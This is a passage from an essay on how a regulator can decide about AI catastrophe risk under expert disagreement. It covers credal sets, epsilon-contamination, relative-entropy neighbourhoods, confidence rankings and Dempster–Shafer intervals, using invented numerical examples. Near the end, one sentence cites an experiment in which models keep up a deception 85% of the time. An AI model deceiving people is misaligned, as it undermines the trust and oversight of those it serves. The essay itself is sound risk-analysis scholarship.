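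The better scale therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If they share an outlook and differ because each makes errors in applying it, averaging log-odds makes sense. If they hold rival worldviews, as the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate seem to, averaging probabilities is closer to what the regulator needs. She can also use both methods, by treating the three lowest estimates as one camp and the two highest as another. Averaging log-odds within each camp gives 0.016% and 9.2%. If she then gives each camp an equal chance of being right, the probability is 4.6%, just too low to justify the precaution that breaks even at 5%. If she gave the concerned camp a 55% chance instead, the probability would be 5.1% and she would take the precaution.

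## Neighbourhoods around a reference estimate

Any way of averaging the panel's estimates gives the regulator a single number, such as the 4.6% from treating the experts as two camps. She may want to rely mainly on that number but still allow for its being wrong. She can do this by taking it as a *reference estimate* and drawing a credal set around it. The reference can come from either kind of pooling or from one trusted expert. Most of the examples below use 0.4%, the panel's median.

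### Epsilon-contamination

The simplest margin for error goes back to the statistician Peter Huber. In *epsilon-contamination*, the regulator gives the reference estimate π a weight of 1 − ε and some alternative q a weight of ε, so that her set contains every probability of the form

(1 − ε)π + εq.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error one considers possible in the reference. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, the set runs from (1 − ε)π to (1 − ε)π + ε. With a reference of 0.4% and ε at 5%, that is 0.38% to 5.38%. Under maxmin she takes the precaution that breaks even at 5%, because the top of the range is slightly higher than that.

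Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, maxmin has a simple form here. An option's lowest expected utility is 1 − ε times its expected utility under the reference, plus ε times its lowest expected utility under any alternative. Take the precaution that costs 25 units and halves the risk of losing 1,000:

| | Under the reference | If catastrophe is certain | Mixture with ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
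| No precaution | −4 | −1,000 | −53.8 |
| Precaution | −27 | −525 | −51.9 |

So ε is the weight she puts on the worst case. This is close to the mild caution that Ellsberg described.

The drawback is that the upper endpoint can never fall below ε, however small the reference is. A reference of one in a million also gives an upper endpoint of just over 5%, so the regulator takes the same precaution whether her best estimate is 0.4% or 0.0001%. She would even take it against extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, to which the 2022 tournament's forecasters gave a probability of about 0.004%. Hardly anyone thinks that estimate has a 5% chance of being worthless, so ε has to depend on the quality of the evidence about each danger.

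The floor also causes trouble when she considers dangers one at a time. Suppose there are twenty kinds of catastrophe, at most one of which can happen, and all have negligible reference estimates. For each kind, a precaution costing 20 units would halve the risk, which makes it worth taking if the risk is above 4%. Every precaution passes this test, because the worst case puts the whole 5% on whichever kind she is considering. Together the precautions cost 400 units, but her set gives at most about a 5% chance that any of the twenty catastrophes happens, an expected loss of 50 units. She avoids the mistake by judging all twenty precautions together.

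### Limiting the alternatives

Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes of alternatives, such as symmetric distributions with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, calculate how far means, variances and probabilities can vary after new data when the alternatives have a single peak. Such restrictions make sense for a quantity like temperature, but a yes-or-no event has no shape to restrict, so the regulator has to limit the alternative probabilities directly.

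An obvious way to limit the alternatives is to keep them within the convex hull of the panel's estimates. If no alternative can exceed 25%, the upper endpoint is 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 1.6%, and she takes only the cheapest precaution. To take the one that breaks even at 5%, she would need an ε of about 19%, compared with 4.6% when the alternatives are unrestricted. The upper endpoint no longer has to be at least ε, but only because the hull assumes that the most worried expert's estimate isn't too low.

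When new evidence arrives, a regulator can contaminate her reference estimate before or after updating. Suppose some reassuring finding is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. With unrestricted alternatives, contaminating first and then updating lowers the upper endpoint from 5.4% to 0.57%. If she updates the reference first, to 0.04%, and then contaminates it with the same ε of 5%, the upper endpoint is still 5.04%, and no amount of reassuring evidence can bring it below 5%. Contaminating first, the order Berger and Berliner study, seems better because the finding is evidence against the alarming alternatives as well.

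### Relative-entropy neighbourhoods

Economists who study how people act on models they don't fully trust usually measure the distance from the reference and include everything within a fixed radius. Their standard measure is *relative entropy*. For a yes-or-no event, the relative entropy of an alternative q from a reference π is

R(q‖π) = q ln(q/π) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − π)).

This is how much evidence against the reference π one observation would give, on average, if the alternative q were true. It is zero when q equals π and grows as q moves away from π.

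No simple formula gives the upper endpoint for a given radius, but trial and error finds it quickly. With a reference of 0.4%, the relative entropy is 0.035 at q = 3% and 0.057 at q = 4%. The upper endpoint for a radius of 0.05 is about 3.7%, where the relative entropy reaches 0.05.

Relative entropy isn't symmetric. Swapping q and π gives the average evidence against the alternative if the *reference* were true, and usually a different endpoint. There are many other measures as well. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, lists nine, including variation distance, which for a yes-or-no event just adds a fixed number of percentage points. Another, a scaled squared difference, is (q − π)²/(2π(1 − π)). The upper endpoints compare as follows:

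| Reference | Contamination, ε = 5% | Relative entropy, radius 0.05 | Reversed, radius 0.05 | Squared difference, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.64% | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 40.0% | 38.7% |

The last three columns use measures that agree closely about small changes to a probability. Their endpoints nearly match at a reference of 25%, but differ by a factor of about 150 at one in a million. With a reference of 0.4%, only the reversed measure justifies the precaution that breaks even at 5%. Theory doesn't settle which measure to use. Hansen and Sargent point out in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that the axioms behind this family of rules don't determine how to measure the penalty for moving to another prior.

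Relative entropy sets no floor for the upper endpoint like the one at ε, but the endpoint falls slowly as the reference shrinks. If the reference falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the upper endpoint only falls from 0.64% to 0.24%. If the reference is exactly zero, the set contains only zero, because every positive probability is infinitely far away. A regulator whose reference model leaves out some route to catastrophe therefore gets no protection against that route, whatever radius she chooses. With the reversed measure, a reference of zero still gives an upper endpoint of 4.9%.

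One reason to prefer the reversed measure for extinction is that it more fairly describes what a regulator can learn in time. In the usual direction, an alternative of 4.9% is far from a reference of one in a million mainly because a catastrophe would be overwhelming evidence against the reference. But she can't use evidence that arrives only with the catastrophe. In the reversed direction, almost all the evidence comes from trials without a catastrophe, and one such trial is only 1.05 times as likely under the reference as under the alternative. The drawback is a floor of 4.9%, which brings back the problem with asteroids.

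The direction is also related to the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) shows that the distribution with the lowest average relative entropy from a group of experts is their logarithmic pool, and that reversing the direction gives their linear pool. For the panel, the logarithmic pool is 0.21% and the linear pool is 5.7%. The choice still matters with a margin for error. A radius of 0.05 in the usual direction extends up to 2.9% around the logarithmic pool and 14.3% around the linear pool. The regulator takes only the cheapest precaution in the first case and all three in the second.

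### A penalty instead of a boundary

A fixed radius treats a probability just inside the boundary as fully possible and one just outside it as impossible. *Multiplier preferences*, which Hansen and Sargent introduced to economics from control theory, replace the boundary with a penalty. The regulator values each option at the lowest value, over all q, of

expected utility under q + λR(q‖π).

A distant alternative matters only if it makes the option look bad enough to outweigh the penalty. With a very large λ, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility under the reference, while with a λ near zero, only the worst outcome matters.

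Hansen and Sargent derive a formula for the minimising probability, which they call "exponential tilting". It multiplies each outcome's reference probability by e^(−U/λ), where U is the outcome's utility, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this multiplies the odds of catastrophe by e^(D/λ), where D is how much worse off the regulator would be if the catastrophe happened.

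Suppose λ is 442 and the reference is 0.4%. If she does nothing, D is 1,000 and the worst-case probability is 3.7%, the same as with a radius of 0.05. If she takes a precaution that halves the risk, D is 500, so the odds rise less and the worst-case probability is 1.2%. This assumes she knows the precaution's success rate and is unsure only about the original risk. The precaution is worth at most 11 units to her, compared with 18.5 under the fixed radius and 2 under plain expected utility. If it cost 15 units, she would take it with the fixed radius and refuse it with the penalty.

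The two versions are therefore not interchangeable here, although economists often switch between them. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on asset prices, explains that they give the same worst-case model for a given path of consumption once λ matches the radius, but a regulator comparing options faces more than one path.

The penalty version also gives larger catastrophes a higher worst-case probability. With λ still at 442, doubling the loss to 2,000 units raises the worst-case probability without the precaution from 3.7% to 27%, and a loss of 5,000 raises it to over 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times as bad as an ordinary disaster can't use the same λ for both unless she treats extinction as practically certain. She could raise λ in proportion to the loss, but then she has to decide how bad extinction is before she can say how seriously to take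 doubts about its probability. A fixed radius avoids this problem because the set of probabilities doesn't depend on the loss.

### Several reference models

The regulator can use more than one reference. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a set of "structured" models, each with some scientific motivation, and assumes that the decision maker fears all of them are wrong. She therefore also considers "unstructured" alternatives, which have no such motivation. The penalty on an alternative depends on its distance from the nearest structured model. An infinite penalty rules out the unstructured alternatives and gives ordinary maxmin over the structured models.

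If the structured models are the panel's convex hull, maxmin with an infinite penalty uses 25%, and any finite penalty makes the regulator more cautious than that. She could then take a precaution that all five experts reject. This may be reasonable if she suspects they share a blind spot. But it goes beyond the experts' disagreement, and she can't infer from their estimates how large the shared error might be.

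Hill compares two versions with a fixed radius. The "minimum" version includes every probability close enough to at least one expert's estimate. The "average" version includes every probability whose average distance from all the experts' estimates is small enough. With equal weights and a radius of 0.1, the minimum version extends up to 46% for the panel and the average version only to 2.4%. At a radius of 0.05, the average version contains no probabilities, because even the panel's logarithmic pool is 0.063 away from the experts on average. The regulator can give the experts different weights, but the upper endpoint of the minimum version never falls below 25%, because each expert's estimate is at distance zero from itself, so it is always included.

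Other recent work separates doubts about which model is right from doubts about the models themselves. Hansen and Sargent give each kind of doubt its own penalty. Melo allows for doubt about the benchmark prior as well as about how far the truth lies from it. These refinements suit a regulator who has detailed models of how AI might cause a catastrophe and distrusts some more than others. If she has only five percentages, the refinements mainly give her more numbers to choose.

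### Setting the radius from data

Economists have a good method for choosing the radius when they have enough data. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes that a decision maker should worry about the alternatives that her data could not easily distinguish from her reference model. It presents this as a practical way to specify the sets of priors that maxmin requires. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses the same method to judge how much caution is plausible.

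The QuantEcon lecture goes through the procedure for US consumption, using 235 quarters of data:

1. Choose a trial value of the penalty or radius and find the worst-case model it implies.
2. Suppose that either the reference model or the worst-case model produced the data, and that a statistician picks whichever makes the data more likely.
3. Calculate how often she would pick the wrong one, averaging the error rates under the two models.

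An error rate near 50% means that the data can barely distinguish the models, so the fear is hard to dismiss. A rate near zero means that the data would show the worst-case model to be false if it were. Economists adjust the penalty or radius until the error rate reaches a level they find reasonable. If that level is 10%, the consumer in the lecture guards against models that lower the average quarterly shock to consumption by a modest amount, up to 0.17 standard deviations.

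For an AI catastrophe, the same procedure excludes almost nothing. Before the event could have happened, the error rate is 50% for every alternative, so the set runs from 0% to 100%. Even knowing the outcome wouldn't narrow the set much. Suppose the statistician knows whether a catastrophe happened by 2100 and has to choose between a reference of 0.4% and an alternative of 80%. She is wrong 0.4% of the time if the reference is true and 20% of the time if the alternative is, which averages to 10.2%. By the 10% standard, the regulator would still have to include 80% in her set.

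Counting years separately adds only a little information. If the risk is the same every year and four years of advanced AI have passed without a catastrophe, the 10% standard excludes annual risks above about 33%, which is higher than anyone on the panel believes. Berger and Berliner's method, which selects the prior in the contaminated class that makes the observations most likely, infers too much from the same data. Because the only observations are years without a catastrophe, it would select the lowest risk in the class every time until a catastrophe happened, even if the true risk were high.

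The regulator could test the estimates against indirect data, such as forecasts of AI progress that have already come true or failed. This is the right approach in principle, because rival models of the danger should imply different predictions about something observable before any catastrophe. But such a test would probably leave both the high and the low estimates in the set, since the 2022 tournament's short-run questions gave no reason to drop either.

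### Whether ε and the radius are arbitrary

When the regulator has no data, a critic can fairly object that she has replaced one invented number with two. She distrusts 0.4%, so she adds an ε of 5%, but she has no more evidence for the 5% than for the 0.4%. The second number often matters more. With unrestricted alternatives and a reference estimate of 0.4%, she takes the precaution that breaks even at 5% if ε is 5% but refuses it if ε is 4%.

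A defender of these methods can answer that the experts' disagreement supplies the missing number, for example by setting ε equal to the share of experts who reject the reference. If only the panel's most worried expert rejects 0.4%, ε is 20%, and with unrestricted alternatives the upper endpoint is 20.3%. But this treats the dissenter as certain of catastrophe, when she said 25%. Capping the alternatives at her estimate lowers the upper endpoint to 5.3%. This is close to the 5.7% from linear pooling because the regulator is now averaging the reference and the dissenting view, weighted by the number of experts on each side. Setting ε this way gives it a clear meaning, but it makes the method almost the same as linear pooling and vulnerable to the same complaint that many experts may be repeating one argument.

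The share also depends on who counts as a dissenter. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, nearly half the respondents answered 10% or more, but only about one in twenty answered 70% or more. If she takes the survey's median of 5% as the reference and leaves the alternatives unrestricted, the upper endpoint is about 50% with a cut-off of 10% and just under 10% with a cut-off of 70%.

The other suggestion is to choose the radius so that the set just reaches a named dissenting expert. From a reference of 0.4%, the expert at 3% is at a relative entropy of 0.035 and the expert at 25% is at 0.82. Reversing the direction of the relative entropy changes 0.82 to 0.27, but a set that just reaches the second expert has an upper endpoint of 25% either way. The advantage is that the choice of measure no longer affects the decision. However, this also makes the measure unnecessary for a single event,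 because the upper endpoint is the named expert's estimate, as it would be in the convex hull of the estimates up to and including hers.

This seems to be the better answer to the critic. The regulator still has to decide which experts to name, but other people can examine that decision. A company that objects to a restriction can ask what the expert at 25% knows, how she reached her estimate, and why the regulator takes her seriously, whereas it has little to say about whether a radius of 0.82 is too large.

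The answer fails if the regulator uses the same radius for another question. Hansen and Miao (2018) raise the general problem of carrying such parameters from one setting to another in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*. The tournament's estimates of extinction from AI provide an example. For 2100, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, a relative entropy of 0.036. For 2030, the median superforecaster said 0.0001% and the median AI expert 0.02%. A radius of 0.036 around the superforecaster's 2030 figure is too wide, because it extends up to 0.48%. A fixed margin in log-odds is too narrow. The 2100 estimates differ by a factor of about eight in the odds, and the same factor would put the upper endpoint for 2030 at only 0.0008%. The regulator therefore needs a dissenting estimate for each question she wants to decide.

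## Nested sets ranked by confidence

A regulator who can't settle on one radius can keep several sets, each inside the next, and choose which to use based on how important the decision is. For a minor decision she might use only her best estimate, and for a major one, a set that includes nearly every estimate she can't rule out.

Hill traces the idea to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who in 1982 gave every probability distribution a number for its "epistemic reliability", although they needed only the order of these numbers. They had no formal account of how the decision at hand determines how much reliability to demand. Hill uses only the order and adds such an account.

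### Confidence in a belief and its probability

Confidence here means how sure someone is of a probability, not how likely the event is. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, compares two urns of black and white balls. An observer has seen two draws from one urn and a million from the other, and half the draws from each were black. Her best estimate of the probability of drawing black is 50% for both urns, but she is far more confident of it for the urn with a million draws. For the urn with two draws, she may still be very confident of a wider range, such as 1% to 99%.

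A *confidence ranking* represents such a person by a family of credal sets, each inside the next, with larger sets for higher levels of confidence. She holds a belief at a given level only if it is true of every probability in that level's set. A larger set rules out fewer probabilities, so fewer beliefs are true of all of them, and those are the beliefs she is surest of.

She could instead put a probability on each probability, but under ordinary expected utility these would average out to a single number. Also, someone who has trouble forming precise probabilities will probably have just as much trouble forming precise weights for them, as Bradley, Helgeson and Hill point out in a passage quoted in Zanetti's *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2023). A confidence ranking needs only comparisons, such as "I am more confident that the risk is below 25% than that it is below 3%."

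The other ingredient is the *cautiousness coefficient*, a function that assigns a set in the ranking to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Hill thinks a belief should influence an important decision only if the person holds it with great confidence. In his view, it would be pedantic to demand that much confidence for a trivial decision and irresponsible to rely on hunches when many lives are at stake. He wants experts to supply the ranking and policy makers to supply the coefficient, though the experts' values may also affect the ranking.

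Using a confidence ranking makes the price per dollar of payout depend on the size of the bet. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least ten black ones, and one of two observed draws was black. Hill thinks someone could reasonably pay at most $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million on black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. If she values money linearly, neither a single probability nor maxmin with a fixed set allows this, because both give the same price per dollar at any stakes. Hill proves that someone who prices bets with a confidence ranking can't end up with a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens, so a critic who thinks stakes shouldn't matter needs a different argument.

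### A ranking for the illustrative panel

For the five invented experts, a simple ranking has the median at its centre, then the middle three estimates, then all five. Maxmin gives these answers:

| Confidence level | Set | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4% alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Medium | 0.1% to 3% | Take | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | 0.0001% to 25% | Take | Take | Take |

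The regulator refuses a precaution exactly when she is confident enough, given the stakes, that the risk is no higher than the break-even probability. She has medium but not high confidence that the risk is at most 5%.

To use the table, she needs a cautiousness coefficient. Suppose she measures stakes by the largest possible loss and uses the low confidence level for losses up to 10 units, the medium level up to 200, and the high level above that. For a 1,000-unit catastrophe, she uses the high level and takes a precaution that costs 25 units and halves the risk, which breaks even if the catastrophe has a 5% probability. For a 100-unit disaster with the same five estimates, a precaution that halves the risk for 2.5 units also breaks even at 5%, but she uses the medium level and refuses it. A regulator with a fixed credal set would treat the two cases alike.

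One version of Hill's rule assigns stakes to each option separately, which can lead her to overpay for the precaution. Suppose she judges doing nothing by the high-level set and the precaution, which she considers safer, by the medium set. The lowest expected utility is then −250 for doing nothing and −15 minus the precaution's cost for taking it, so she would pay up to 235 units for the precaution. That corresponds to a break-even probability of 47%, far above the panel's highest estimate. She avoids this by using one set for both options.

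Hill also allows other decision rules. Under the *unanimity rule*, the decision maker prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. This rule keeps each "refuse" in the table but gives no answer in place of each "take".

The ranking is open to dispute because five point estimates contain no information about how confident anyone is. Taking the middle three estimates as the medium set gives every expert equal weight. Hill describes a different approach, in which a scientific community's leading researchers form the innermost set and wider sets add full professors, then active researchers, and finally everyone else. If the experts at 3% and 25% were the leading researchers, every set would have an upper endpoint of 25%, and the decision-maker would take all three precautions at every level.

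### Weights instead of levels

At any given level, a confidence ranking counts an estimate fully or not at all. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed a more gradual method, which gives each probability in the set a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the best supported. They judge an option by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available option. For each option, the decision maker multiplies the expected regret under each probability by that probability's weight and takes the largest result. The decision maker then picks the option whose largest result is smallest.

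Suppose the regulator gives the 0.4% estimate a weight of 1, the 0.1% and 3% estimates a weight of 0.5 each, and the two extreme estimates a weight of 0.1 each. Refusing the precaution that costs 25 units would be a 100-unit mistake if the 25% estimate were right, so her largest weighted regret from refusing is 10. Her largest weighted regret from taking it is 23, because taking it would be a 23-unit mistake if the 0.4% estimate were right. She therefore refuses it, but she would take it if the 25% estimate had a weight above 0.23. With the original weights, she takes the precaution that costs 5 units and refuses the one that costs 50, as she does at the medium level of the ranking.

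Doubling every cost and loss doubles every regret, so the choice no longer depends on the stakes. But the exact weights now matter, and she may have no good reason to choose 0.25 over 0.2. Hill makes a similar complaint about other methods that need numerical degrees of confidence, because experts can more easily say which belief they are more confident in than how much more confident they are.

### Climate, hurricanes and earthquakes

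The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports both probability and confidence. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, uses its findings on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC has high confidence that sensitivity is "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) between 2.5 and 4°C, and medium confidence that it is "very likely" (at least 90%) below 5°C.

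These statements translate into sets of distributions. The high-confidence set allows up to a 34% chance that climate sensitivity is above 5°C. The medium-confidence set lies inside it and allows at most 10%. If a sea wall is worth building only when that chance exceeds 20%, a planner who relied only on high-confidence findings would build it. She would not build it if she also accepted medium-confidence findings.

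Zanetti reports that Roussos, Bradley and Frigg used confidence rankings to price hurricane insurance, taking the probabilities from a group of hurricane models. Where several models' ranges overlap, an analyst can treat the overlap as the most robust part and place it near the centre of the nested sets.

Zanetti extends the approach to probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how often a site will suffer earthquakes of a given strength. They usually build a tree of modelling choices, ask experts to weight each branch, and average the results. For earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 in Italy, the eleven models in a recent national assessment gave between about 3 and 17 a year, with a weighted average of 5.7. The experts' two highest-rated models gave 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti would ask the experts how confident they are in the final frequency itself. If they thought 4.75 and 6.1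 were both plausible but a value in between, such as 5.4, was not, the innermost set would have two separate parts, making it what Roussos calls "gappy".

An innermost set with a gap in it might describe the debate about AI better than the panel's median. Treating the panel as two camps gave pooled estimates of 0.016% and 9.2%. If the innermost set contains both figures, its upper endpoint is 9.2%, so even when the stakes are lowest, the regulator takes the precaution that breaks even at 5%. With the median at the centre, she takes it only when the stakes are highest. The models in the Italian assessment could also be scored against recorded earthquakes, but nobody can score models of an AI catastrophe that way, so the ranking has to rest much more on the experts' confidence in their own estimates.

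### Combining several experts' rankings

If each expert has her own confidence ranking, the regulator needs a way to merge them. Hill proposes one based on the idea that people are less willing to compromise on beliefs they hold with more confidence. It works as follows:

1. Choose a confidence level for each expert, which need not be the same for all. Each expert keeps the beliefs she holds with at least that much confidence and sets the others aside.
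2. Check whether the remaining beliefs are consistent. If some probabilities lie in every expert's set at the chosen levels, those probabilities form a consensus.
3. Give the consensus a confidence level for the group, such as the average, the highest or the lowest of the individual levels.
4. Repeat this for every combination of individual levels. The group's set at any level contains every probability that belongs to a consensus at that level or below.

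Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert have these rankings, with level 2 the most confident:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 0.1% to 3% | 0.01% to 12% |
| Worried expert | 25% | 10% to 40% | 2% to 60% |

If both keep their level 1 beliefs, they contradict each other. If the worried expert falls back to level 2 while the sceptic stays at level 1, they can agree on 2% to 3%. If the sceptic falls back instead, they can agree on 10% to 12%. Both compromises have an average level of 1.5, so the group's set at that level contains both ranges. At level 2, the group's set runs from 2% to 12%.

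The upper endpoint is 12% in either case. The regulator takes the precaution that breaks even at 10% but would refuse one that breaks even at 15%, which she would take if she used the convex hull of the two best guesses. Adding a third expert who was confident that the risk is below 8% would narrow the set further, whereas adding an expert can never narrow the hull.

The method works only if the experts agree on something once they have set aside enough of their less confident beliefs, and Hill assumes they will. If the sceptic were sure at every level of confidence that the risk is below 1%, these two would never reach a consensus. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics' highest final estimate was 2%, below the concerned participants' lowest of 2.4%. But these were best guesses, and the participants may have shared less precise beliefs that they held with more confidence.

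When experts give only single probabilities, the regulator can build each ranking from neighbourhoods around that expert's estimate, with larger radii for higher confidence levels. If she averages the confidence levels, the centre of the combined ranking is the linear or logarithmic pool of the estimates, depending on how she measures distance. Hill takes this to mean that each pooling formula contains a hidden assumption about the experts' confidence. In particular, using the standard measures of distance means assuming that an expert is equally sure of herself on every subject.

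### Agreement for opposite reasons

Hill shows why that assumption matters with a central bank committee of two economists, who are considering an interest rate rise. They agree that the decision depends on whether the rise would have only a limited effect on both the labour market and real estate. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate. They give these probabilities of a limited effect:

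| | Labour market | Real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Laura and Ray agree on a 9% probability of trouble in both real estate and the labour market, so linear pooling gives 9% whatever weights the committee uses. But their agreement is *spurious*, like that of the two experts who disagreed about misuse and loss of control, because Laura expects trouble in real estate and Ray expects it in the labour market. Each expects trouble in the sector they know less well.

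Ordinary weights can't fix this, because a higher weight for Laura on the labour market also gives her more influence on real estate. Under Hill's rule, each economist can have more confidence on one subject than on the other. If the specialist on each sector counts three times as much as the non-specialist, the combined probability is 70% for each sector. The probability of both can then no longer be 9%, because two events that each have a 70% chance must happen together at least 40% of the time. If the economists have very little confidence in their joint estimate, the rule gives 40% for both. If they mainly believe that the two sectors are independent, it gives 49%.

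An invented case about AI has the same structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI systems can design a pandemic pathogen and that the world's defences would fail to contain it. A machine learning researcher gives the first condition a probability of 60% and the second 5%. A biosecurity specialist gives the first 5% and the second 60%. Both treat the conditions as independent, so both put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and reject a precaution that is worthwhile only if that probability is above 5%.

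With the same three-to-one weights, each condition gets a probability of about 46%. If the regulator keeps the experts' belief that the conditions are independent, the risk is about 21%, and she takes even the precaution that breaks even at 10%. If she uses their joint estimates instead, as in the version that gave 40% for the economists, the risk stays at 3%. That is consistent with the 46% figures, because two events that each have a 46% chance need not coincide at all. But it would imply that if AI could design the pathogen, defences would fail only about 6% of the time, although both experts think the conditions are unrelated. For unlikely catastrophes, Hill's rule therefore corrects spurious unanimity only if somebody asks the experts how the conditions are related.

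### Comparing confidence between people

Setting aside "low-confidence" beliefs makes sense only if the experts mean the same thing by low confidence. A confidence ranking only orders one person's beliefs, so two experts who both say "high confidence" may have very different standards.

Hill proposes to solve this the way people already check that they mean the same thing by a probability. Two people who say 25% can both compare the event with drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 15 blue ones. For confidence, Hill uses an urn with 20 red or blue balls in an unknown mix. Observers see an even number of draws, with the ball put back each time, and exactly half are red. They then consider the judgement that the next ball has at least a 40% chance of being red. Observers who see more draws have more reason to be confident in this judgement, although the share of red is still half.

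An expert can place her beliefs on this scale. If she is as confident that the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 3% as she would be in the urn judgement after ten draws, her confidence level for that belief is ten draws. A colleague who would need 100 draws to match his confidence in the same belief is more confident than she is. If every mix of balls is equally likely beforehand, the probability that at least 8 of the 20 are red is 68% after two draws, 81% after ten and 99.6% after 100. Hill mentions this kind of calculation as one possible measure of the weight of evidence, without endorsing it. He has also put a tool online that elicits people's confidence on such a scale.

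The scale works best for evidence that resembles a sample. But much of the evidence about AI catastrophe consists of arguments and analogies, and an expert may have no idea whether these should count as much as ten draws or a thousand. Hill leaves open whether all evidence can be compared on one scale.

Even if a perfect scale ensured that experts meant the same thing by their confidence, they could still be overconfident. Under Hill's rule, an overconfident expert gives up less than the others and pulls the result towards her own view. The rule allows the regulator to guard against this by setting the confidence levels herself, according to how much she trusts each expert on each subject, but the quality of her ranking then depends on how well she judges the experts.

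### Extinction and the widest set

A rule that uses larger sets for higher stakes seems to lead to the widest set in every decision about AI catastrophe, because hardly anything matters more than human extinction. The smaller sets would then play no part in the decision. If the sets keep widening, as neighbourhoods do when the radius grows, the widest one runs from 0% to 100%, which is no more informative than admitting complete ignorance.

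One reply is that higher stakes call for a larger set, but not necessarily the largest. Hill imagines Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking and are each considering a bet with $1 billion at stake on an urn they know nothing about. Ann allows any probability of black from 0 to 1, while Bob uses only the range from 0.25 to 0.75, because he is more willing to rely on beliefs he holds with limited confidence. A regulator could likewise use the panel's medium set even for extinction. Hill does define the cautiousness coefficient so that every set in the ranking is used for some decision, which means the widest set would apply to extinction if nothing has higher stakes. That looks like a technical convenience, since a set that no decision uses could not be inferred from a person's choices. The reply is coherent, but it gives the regulator no reason to stop at 3% instead of 25%.

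She could also measure the stakes by how much difference the decision can make. A small reporting rule that costs 0.05 units and removes a thousandth of the risk can save at most 1 unit, even though the catastrophe would cost 1,000. She would judge the rule by the low-level set and refuse it, because it breaks even at 5%. However, 500 such rules might together halve the risk at a cost of 25 units. The package also breaks even at 5%, but it can save up to 500 units, so she would judge it by the widest set and accept it. Her decision would depend on whether she considered the rules one at a time or in a single bill.

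The regulator could also keep the widest set and replace maxmin with the *Hurwicz rule*, which Hill's framework also permits. This rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utility. If she gives the lowest a weight of 30%, she decides as if the risk were about 7.5% (30% of 25%, plus a tiny contribution from the lowest probability in the set). She takes the precaution that breaks even at 5% and refuses the one that breaks even at 10%. The most worried expert no longer determines the decision alone, but she also has to justify the 30% weight.

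The most convincing reply is that a set can stay narrow even at high confidence if the evidence is good. After a million draws, the observer's estimate for the urn barely widens at any reasonable confidence level. Using a long historical record, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters and experts both put the probability of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%. If they were highly confident that the probability is below 0.01%, the regulator would refuse a precaution that breaks even at 1%, even though extinction is at stake. High stakes therefore lead to expensive precautions only when the evidence is also poor.

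The evidence about AI is poor, so this reply doesn't by itself bring the upper endpoint below 25%. But it does suggest that surveys, which mostly collect best guesses, should ask each expert for the highest risk they can't confidently rule out. The regulator needs that number for a decision about extinction. It could be well above the expert's best guess, and the regulator can't work it out from the five estimates alone.

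## Belief and plausibility intervals

Surveys could also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), which uses *Dempster–Shafer theory*. In ordinary probability, an expert must divide 100% between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but Dempster–Shafer theory lets her leave some of it unassigned, so her answer becomes a range.

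### The die with three unseen sides

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers then describe the chance of rolling a star:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side certainly has a star, so it is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides certainly have no star, so it is 4/6.
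- The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones.

The gap between belief and plausibility is called *ignorance*, and for the die it is 3/6. Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N, which equals C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

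This lets evidence partly support a claim without the rest counting as support for its opposite. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury's belief in his guilt is 80%, but the 20% chance that she is unreliable is not evidence that he is innocent, so the plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes more from lack of knowledge than from chance. An experiment may show that models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

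### What a stated probability leaves open

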